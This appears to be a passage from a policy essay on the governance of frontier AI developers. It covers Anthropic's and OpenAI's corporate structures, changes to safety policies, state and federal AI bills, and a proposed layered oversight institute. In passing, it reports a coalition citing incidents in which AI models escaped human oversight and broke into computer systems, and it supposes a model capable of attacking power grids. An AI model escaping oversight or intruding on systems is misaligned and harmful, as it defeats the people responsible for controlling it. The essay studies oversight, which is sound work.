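Outsiders have one new legal tool, a Delaware law that lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public purpose. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Winning is much harder, since the law protects almost any informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's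 benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Public benefit status is more useful for protecting directors than for suing them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

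### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in November 2023 its board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety, had caused the dismissal. The board had undisputed legal authority but could not enforce its decision, which should trouble anyone who relies on an employee vote to settle a similar conflict at Anthropic.

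In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have challenged the change in court, because charity law makes them guardians of a non-profit's assets. They agreed not to object in return for a set of undertakings:

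- The foundation appoints and removes every director of the company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors consider only the mission and set shareholders' returns aside.
- A Safety and Security Committee inside the foundation can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
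- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a month before the one-year deadline, the foundation appointed Christiano, who is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

The committee has more formal power than the prospectus gives Anthropic's trustees, but it must act to use that power. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when it was created, so a costly delay would hurt the overseer too. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker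 that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also considers the settlement better than earlier plans, which would have left the non-profit with little to do but make grants.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The Trust elects four, the founders in effect elect three | The foundation elects all of them |
| Who chooses the overseers | The trustees | The foundation's directors |
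| Overseers' financial stake | None | 26% of the company |
| Who can push back from inside | Founders and employees | Directors who sit on both boards |
| Who can enforce from outside | Shareholders | Two state attorneys general |

Attorneys general are better placed than shareholders to defend the public, and the president cannot dismiss them. But their leverage was greatest before they agreed to the restructuring, because unwinding it now would affect thousands of investors and employees. An attorney general with other priorities could also leave a breach unchallenged, and members of the public generally have no standing to sue instead.

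### Amending a safety policy

A company's charter determines who is in charge, and its safety policy sets out what they have promised to do. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and committed the company to pause training or delay release if the safeguards for a level were not ready. Under the policy's amendment rule, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text before it takes effect, but the rule sets no minimum notice period. The Trust can block a change only through the directors it has chosen.

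| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for models that can automate AI research | Full tests after six months of further development instead of three, and no more promise to define the next level of safeguards before building models that need the current one |
| March 2025 | A further threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction | Nothing major |
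| May 2025 | Nothing major | Security rules no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review of some, and a public roadmap of safety goals | The promise to stop alone if safeguards are not ready |

The timing of the May 2025 change drew the most suspicion. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied those security rules. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had relaxed a standard just as it was about to take effect. The change can be defended on its merits, since it is extremely hard to stop a skilled employee who already works with a model's weights from stealing them, and the rules still covered criminal gangs and most other thieves. However, the company knew about that difficulty when it wrote the rules.

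The February 2026 version went furthest. Anthropic published it on the day it took effect and gave three reasons: tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less willing to regulate, and one company could not achieve the safeguards for the most dangerous models alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals carried on. The least careful developers would then set the pace.

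Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told the magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more harshly that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

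Anthropic's first reason is a lesson from experience, because nobody knew in 2023 how hard it would be to interpret the tests. The other two concern the behaviour of governments and rivals. They may justify the change, but in giving them Anthropic openly admits that competition influenced its decision, which is the situation the original promise was meant for.

Both companies had already made their rules depend partly on what competitors did. Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with conditions such as publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but if every developer has one, a single careless company can release all the others from their promises.

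### Competition, money and outside enforcement

Investors cannot vote out Anthropic's founders or trustees, but the company still needs a great deal of money. Zinner calculates from the prospectus that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. Suppliers that hold non-voting shares also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to influence a safety decision, but the company's bills will make a long pause harder to afford than its charter suggests.

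Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but on 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No published rule forced the delay, and the same people can decide against the next one. The company's structure lets them choose caution against investors' wishes, but very little obliges them to.

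Outside enforcement can supply some of that obligation without fixing the details of the policy. Securities law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a listed company has to be more careful about how it describes its safeguards. Laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks, such as California's SB 53, add a public enforcer. Both kinds of law mainly punish a company for misdescribing or breaking its policy, so a company can avoid much of the risk by openly weakening the policy first.

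The undertakings to the attorneys general come closer to a real restraint because OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone. A safety policy could work the same way. The company could tighten it immediately, but loosening it would require the Trust's consent and ninety days' public notice, and an outside party could sue if the company skipped either step. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have made its May 2025 change, but it could not have applied the change to Claude Opus 4 without delaying the model.

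## What should an AI oversight law fix, and what should it leave open?

A company can weaken its own safety policy, so firmer limits have to come from a law that somebody else controls. Legislators then have to decide how much to settle now. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argue that the law should settle much of what the government can find out, but leave open most questions about what developers may do. They want to keep good choices available, which they call "optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now, but spend freely on the information, staff and legal powers they would need if heavy rules became necessary.

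### Building capacity first

The strategy rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will create or how best to govern them.
- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
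- It takes years to build the capacity for that oversight, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock don't argue for the first assumption, and write for people who already find it plausible. If it holds, they think the cost to the public hardly matters, and a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would still be worth funding. But they do take costs to innovation seriously, so they choose measures that place few demands on companies.

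Developers would publish what they can without harming themselves, and confidentially report sensitive material, such as internal safety test results, to a government office. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the idea. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Employees would be free to report a serious danger even when nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so Winter and Bullock support a broader federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley.

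They would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, a basis in law and more money. Britain spends about ten times as much on its own institute. An agency would define which models the law covers, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had something to replace them with. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a law that blocked state rules without replacing them would probably last for years.

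Their main reason for not writing detailed rules yet is that governments predict technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of their measures only gather information and that elected officials can supervise the agency. They accept that flexible rules give the public less say than statutes do, but think an unprepared government would act even less democratically in a crisis, for example by rushing to take over AI development. They take most seriously the danger that a government will use new powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They doubt that private regulation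 is enough, since the best-known private schemes all need a competent public office to license the regulators.

### What the strategy leaves unanswered

Waiting favours AI developers, who can build and release what they like in the meantime. If the government later wants to impose limits, industry will be defending existing practice, which is usually the winning side in Washington. Winter and Bullock support if-then rules for particular duties but name no condition that would end the waiting period. Bullock (2026) restated the case in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, and a reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

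Critics also fear that a mild law will pass in place of a strong one. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was weaker than the leading bill in Congress, might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop, and could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No one has reported that Winter and Bullock had any part in that bill, and they want auditing and reporting duties that companies can't refuse. Still, a company that prefers light duties can easily borrow their language.

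Their answer on abuse is weaker than when they published it in April. They rely partly on the White House to supervise agencies, which *Trump v. Slaughter* has since put almost entirely under the president's control. White House supervision can't restrain a president who misuses the powers. Bullock conceded in July that he could not promise there would be no abuse, but added that companies might still prefer a competent regulator to a clumsy one if the public suddenly demanded action.

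The first and fourth assumptions also conflict if AI develops quickly. If transformative AI is two years away and a competent agency takes four years to build, the government will have to act before it is ready. Winter and Bullock accept that an imminent danger could make real regulation necessary. By that reasoning, someone who expects very fast progress should want some limits now.

### Limits now, or no new powers

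In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate asking for binding limits. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and broken into computer systems. They argued that voluntary transparency shows the public only what companies choose to disclose. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to be free to go further.

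The coalition asked Congress for a law that lets officials set standards, not for the standards themselves, so its disagreement with Winter and Bullock is narrower than it looks. Both sides want audits, access and a capable agency, but they differ on whether developers should have to meet a safety standard as soon as one exists. Winter and Bullock can say that a bad standard may be hard to remove, while the coalition can say that nobody can undo the damage from a model that causes a disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

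Libertarian opponents of new powers, such as Adam Thierer, defend "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Their best example is nuclear power, where strict rules arguably caused many early deaths from air pollution by keeping dirtier power stations running. Other opponents accept oversight but distrust fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes private verifiers, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

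*Slaughter* makes the libertarian argument stronger, because any power that Congress gives a federal regulator is now a power for the president. But presidents already have broad powers that can reach AI. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, no AI law specified what evidence it needed. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Without an AI law, officials would therefore still have a blunt power and no published standard for using it.

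### Commissions that return on a schedule

Because finance changes faster than its rules, Kathryn Judge and Dan Awrey, scholars of financial regulation, have proposed commissions that would reconvene on a fixed schedule to examine those rules, whether or not there had just been a crisis. The rules would stay in force if Congress ignored a commission's report, so opponents couldn't get rid of them through delay. A commission would also be freer than the agency to say that the agency is the problem, because it would be an outside body.

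Every twenty years, Florida convenes a 37-member commission to propose changes to its constitution. The governor and the leaders of the legislature choose most of the members, and the commission can send amendments straight to the voters. Voters rejected all eight proposals in 1978, approved eight of nine in 1998, and approved all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. One of the seven combined a ban on offshore drilling with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces, so people who wanted one had to vote for both.

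Congress gave commissions more force when it wanted to close military bases that individual members would defend. Under a 1990 law, commissions drew up lists of closures in 1991, 1993 and 1995. The president had to approve or reject each list as a whole, and an approved list took effect unless Congress voted it down within 45 days, which it never did. Congress allowed one more round in 2005 and has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another, so the schedule lasted only as long as legislators wanted it.

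The interval for AI would have to be two or three years. The commission could not amend a statute, but Congress could promise a prompt vote in both chambers on the commission's draft bill. Either chamber could break that promise because each controls its own procedure, but it would have to do so openly.

### What two states have fixed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

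| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The attorney general enforces it, and the state's emergency office receives incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general bringing lawsuits |
| Who can dismiss them | Nobody can dismiss the attorney general at will, because voters elect the holder | The governor can dismiss the department's head |
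| Money | The state budget | Charges on the developers it oversees |
| Updating definitions | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's technology department | The legislature |
| Expiry or review | No expiry, yearly recommendations | No expiry, yearly report |
| Other governments' rules | Blocks new city and county rules on the same subject | Adds to other states' laws |

Both laws set their coverage thresholds in the statute, at 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. This reassures small companies, but only legislators can change the thresholds. California's yearly advice can prompt legislators to review the thresholds but cannot change them.

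The duty to publish a plan should stay useful for longer, because developers write the technical details and can revise them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees a consensus forming around such plans. The weakness is that developers can also loosen them. A company that does so in California has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's consent. Illinois will add yearly audits from 2028. None of the states has a team that can test the models itself.

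### What Congress is proposing

Congress has moved away from blocking state laws since the Senate rejected the House's moratorium in 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), it would block state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but judged that the block would make it do more harm than good. In July the same sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped new state laws only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

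By December there were three main proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them.

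Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but don't discuss money, dismissal or expiry. Unless a bill provides otherwise, an office in the Commerce Department depends on the annual budget, the president can have its head dismissed, only Congress can change the definitions, and the law lasts until Congress repeals it. The table calls these rules "default". For the FRONTIER Act, the entries on money, dismissal, definitions and review come from the July text.

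| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the commerce secretary |
| Who tests models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | No binding safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the secretary can block them |
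| Who can dismiss the head | The commerce secretary | Default | Default |
| Money | Limited fees and no set budget | Default | Default |
| Updating definitions | The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them | Default | Default, though officials set the safety standards |
| Expiry or review | Thresholds reviewed every two years, rules for safety plans every year | Default | Default, with most duties starting after 18 months |
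| State law | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detail, but it entrenches the wrong things. It sets out revenue and spending thresholds at length, yet creates the regulator in one line of the definitions section. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill includes no budget and no power to hire experts above normal government pay. The June draft had both, and would have given CAISI $100 million a year, up from $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The post also notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, while the commerce secretary would appoint this one without Senate confirmation.

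The regulator could raise the law's thresholds by rule but could not lower them. Raising the 10²⁶ computing threshold would remove models from the law, which would keep small firms from being drawn in as training runs grow. But as algorithms improve, developers could reach the same capabilities with less computation and fall outside the law. Every two years, the regulator would have to publish its reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged, but it could not lower the threshold even if it concluded that it should.

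The bill's treatment of private verifiers is better. Each verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the regulator must withdraw its licence if the methods become obsolete. A verifier can therefore change its tests without waiting for a new rule. However, the companies hire and pay the auditors who check whether the companies follow their own plans. The auditors may not have a financial stake in the companies, but they will still want to be hired again, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

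The SAFE AI Act leaves most decisions to officials. Jacobs describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated research. These are large powers for an agency whose leaders the president can replace at any time. A president who opposed oversight could leave them unused, and one who wanted to favour a company could set the limits to suit it.

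### A layered design

The proposals suggest a way to combine the positions, illustrated by the design below, which no legislature has considered. Like a tiered constitution, it makes some parts of the law harder to change than others, fixing how facts are found while leaving the numbers open to revision.

| Layer | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | An institute tests AI models for large-scale dangers | Congress, by a new law |
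| Leadership | One head with a ten-year term | Congress alone can dismiss the head |
| Money | A levy on the largest developers, paid out automatically | Congress, by a new law |
| Access and publication | Developers must open their models to the institute, including models they use only internally, and the institute must publish its findings within 60 days | Congress, by a new law |
| Coverage and tests | The Commerce Department sets thresholds and pass marks | The department, on published evidence |
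| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department can issue a 30-day order | A federal court can extend or cancel it |

The institute would belong to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, because the president can control any federal body that issues orders. Congress can make private firms report to its own officers. Since 1995 federal lobbyists have had to file reports with officers of the House and Senate, and federal prosecutors enforce the duty. Hands-on testing demands more of firms than filing reports, so developers would probably challenge it in court. The law would require developers to give the institute access, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the requirement.

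The levy can be small. The July FRONTIER text reserves its strictest duties for developers that spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. If five companies each spent that much, a levy of 0.6% would raise $100 million a year, as much as the June draft offered CAISI.

Because an ordinary majority could repeal all of this, the design needs defenders. States could agree to accept the institute's report in place of their own audits. Developers would then have a reason to keep the institute open, because separate state audits would return if Congress closed it.

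The Commerce Department could tighten a test within 30 days. To loosen one, it would have to publish results showing that the newly exempt models were safe, then wait 180 days. In the expected-loss model, the gain came from distinguishing good changes from bad ones, so the design requires public evidence rather than large majorities. Congress would have to exempt the tests from ordinary rule-making, which takes years. The FRONTIER Act requires its regulator to update the rules for safety plans every year but keeps the slow rule-making procedure.

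Each test would lapse after two years unless the department showed that it still separated safe models from dangerous ones. If a test lapsed, developers would have to give the institute 90 days with every new model before releasing it, so they would have a reason to want a good replacement. A commission would review the whole arrangement every three years, including whether the bias towards stricter tests had kept useful products off the market.

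### A sudden jump in capability

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model, which it uses only internally, can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. Under the state laws, the public might learn of this from a report weeks later. Under the layered design, the institute already has access to internal models, so it can test this one before release. The Commerce Department can order a 30-day halt and, if the model fell below the compute threshold, lower the threshold.

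The design would first fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed pre-release check, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. For example, if CAISI has three teams and each needs six weeks per model, it can test 26 models a year. Five developers that each release one important update a month would produce 60. If developers may release a model once the 90 days are over, more than half of the models would be released untested. If they must wait for the result, the queue would grow by 34 models a year.

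More money would shorten the queue, but there may be no reliable test for a new kind of danger. A judge asked to extend the 30-day order would then have to choose between the developer's confident experts and officials who can only say that they are worried. The order would also not affect a foreign developer with a similar model.

Starting late would make all of this worse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties begin 18 months after it passes. If developers moved at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they once made in three years. The layered design would need about 18 months too, to hire staff, unless CAISI's testers moved to the new institute on the first day. CAISI has lost senior people, including Paul Christiano.

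### A hostile president

A president who opposed oversight could tell the Commerce Department to issue no orders, and nobody could make it act. But the institute would keep working and publishing findings that states and courts could use. The president could not dismiss its head, and the White House budget office, which controls the release of money to the rest of the government, does not do so for Congress's own agencies. If the president refused to nominate a new head, the deputy would be in charge. The consumer bureau's leaders, by contrast, could shut most of it down from inside.

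The president could still interfere by controlling classified information. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons may use such information, and the president decides who sees it. Officials could refuse clearances to the institute's staff or classify a finding before publication. The institute could publish a short statement that a model had failed a test, without details, but a hostile official would dispute even that.

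A president might instead use oversight to punish a company. The design limits this by ending a halt after 30 days and having a judge then review the evidence. The July FRONTIER bill had similar safeguards for emergency orders, with a hearing, court review and reports to Congress (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But an official could avoid these safeguards by using export controls again. To close that gap, Congress would have to require the same evidence for any restriction on a commercial AI model, and presidents of both parties would resist that limit on their national security powers.

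If the president's party also controlled Congress, the party could end the levy by a simple majority in a budget law, the way Congress cut the consumer bureau's funding ceiling. Some developers might object because state audits would return, but that threat would not stop a majority that was also ready to block the state laws.

### A captured agency

Now suppose that the president is indifferent and the industry's friends run the Commerce Department. They could not quietly raise the threshold, because loosening it requires published results and a 180-day wait. In that time the institute could publish its own tests, and state attorneys general or rival companies could sue over false evidence. Each test has an end date because the department could otherwise weaken the rules by leaving the tests unchanged while the models improved.

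A captured department could use a favourable study to renew a useless test. Judges usually defer to an agency on technical questions, so the lawsuit would probably fail unless the institute had evidence that the test no longer worked. The commission would bring the problem to Congress within three years. By then developers might have released several generations of models under the weak test, and some might have published the weights.

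Capture of the institute by the industry would be worse, because the protections against a hostile president would then protect the industry's allies. The institute needs staff with industry experience, and many of them will expect to work for a developer later. A head with a ten-year term could soften the reports for years without breaking a rule. Congress could dismiss the head only by a joint resolution, which the president may veto, so a president who sided with the industry could keep a friendly head in place. A shorter term would let Congress replace such a head sooner, but it would also give each new administration a chance to choose the head.
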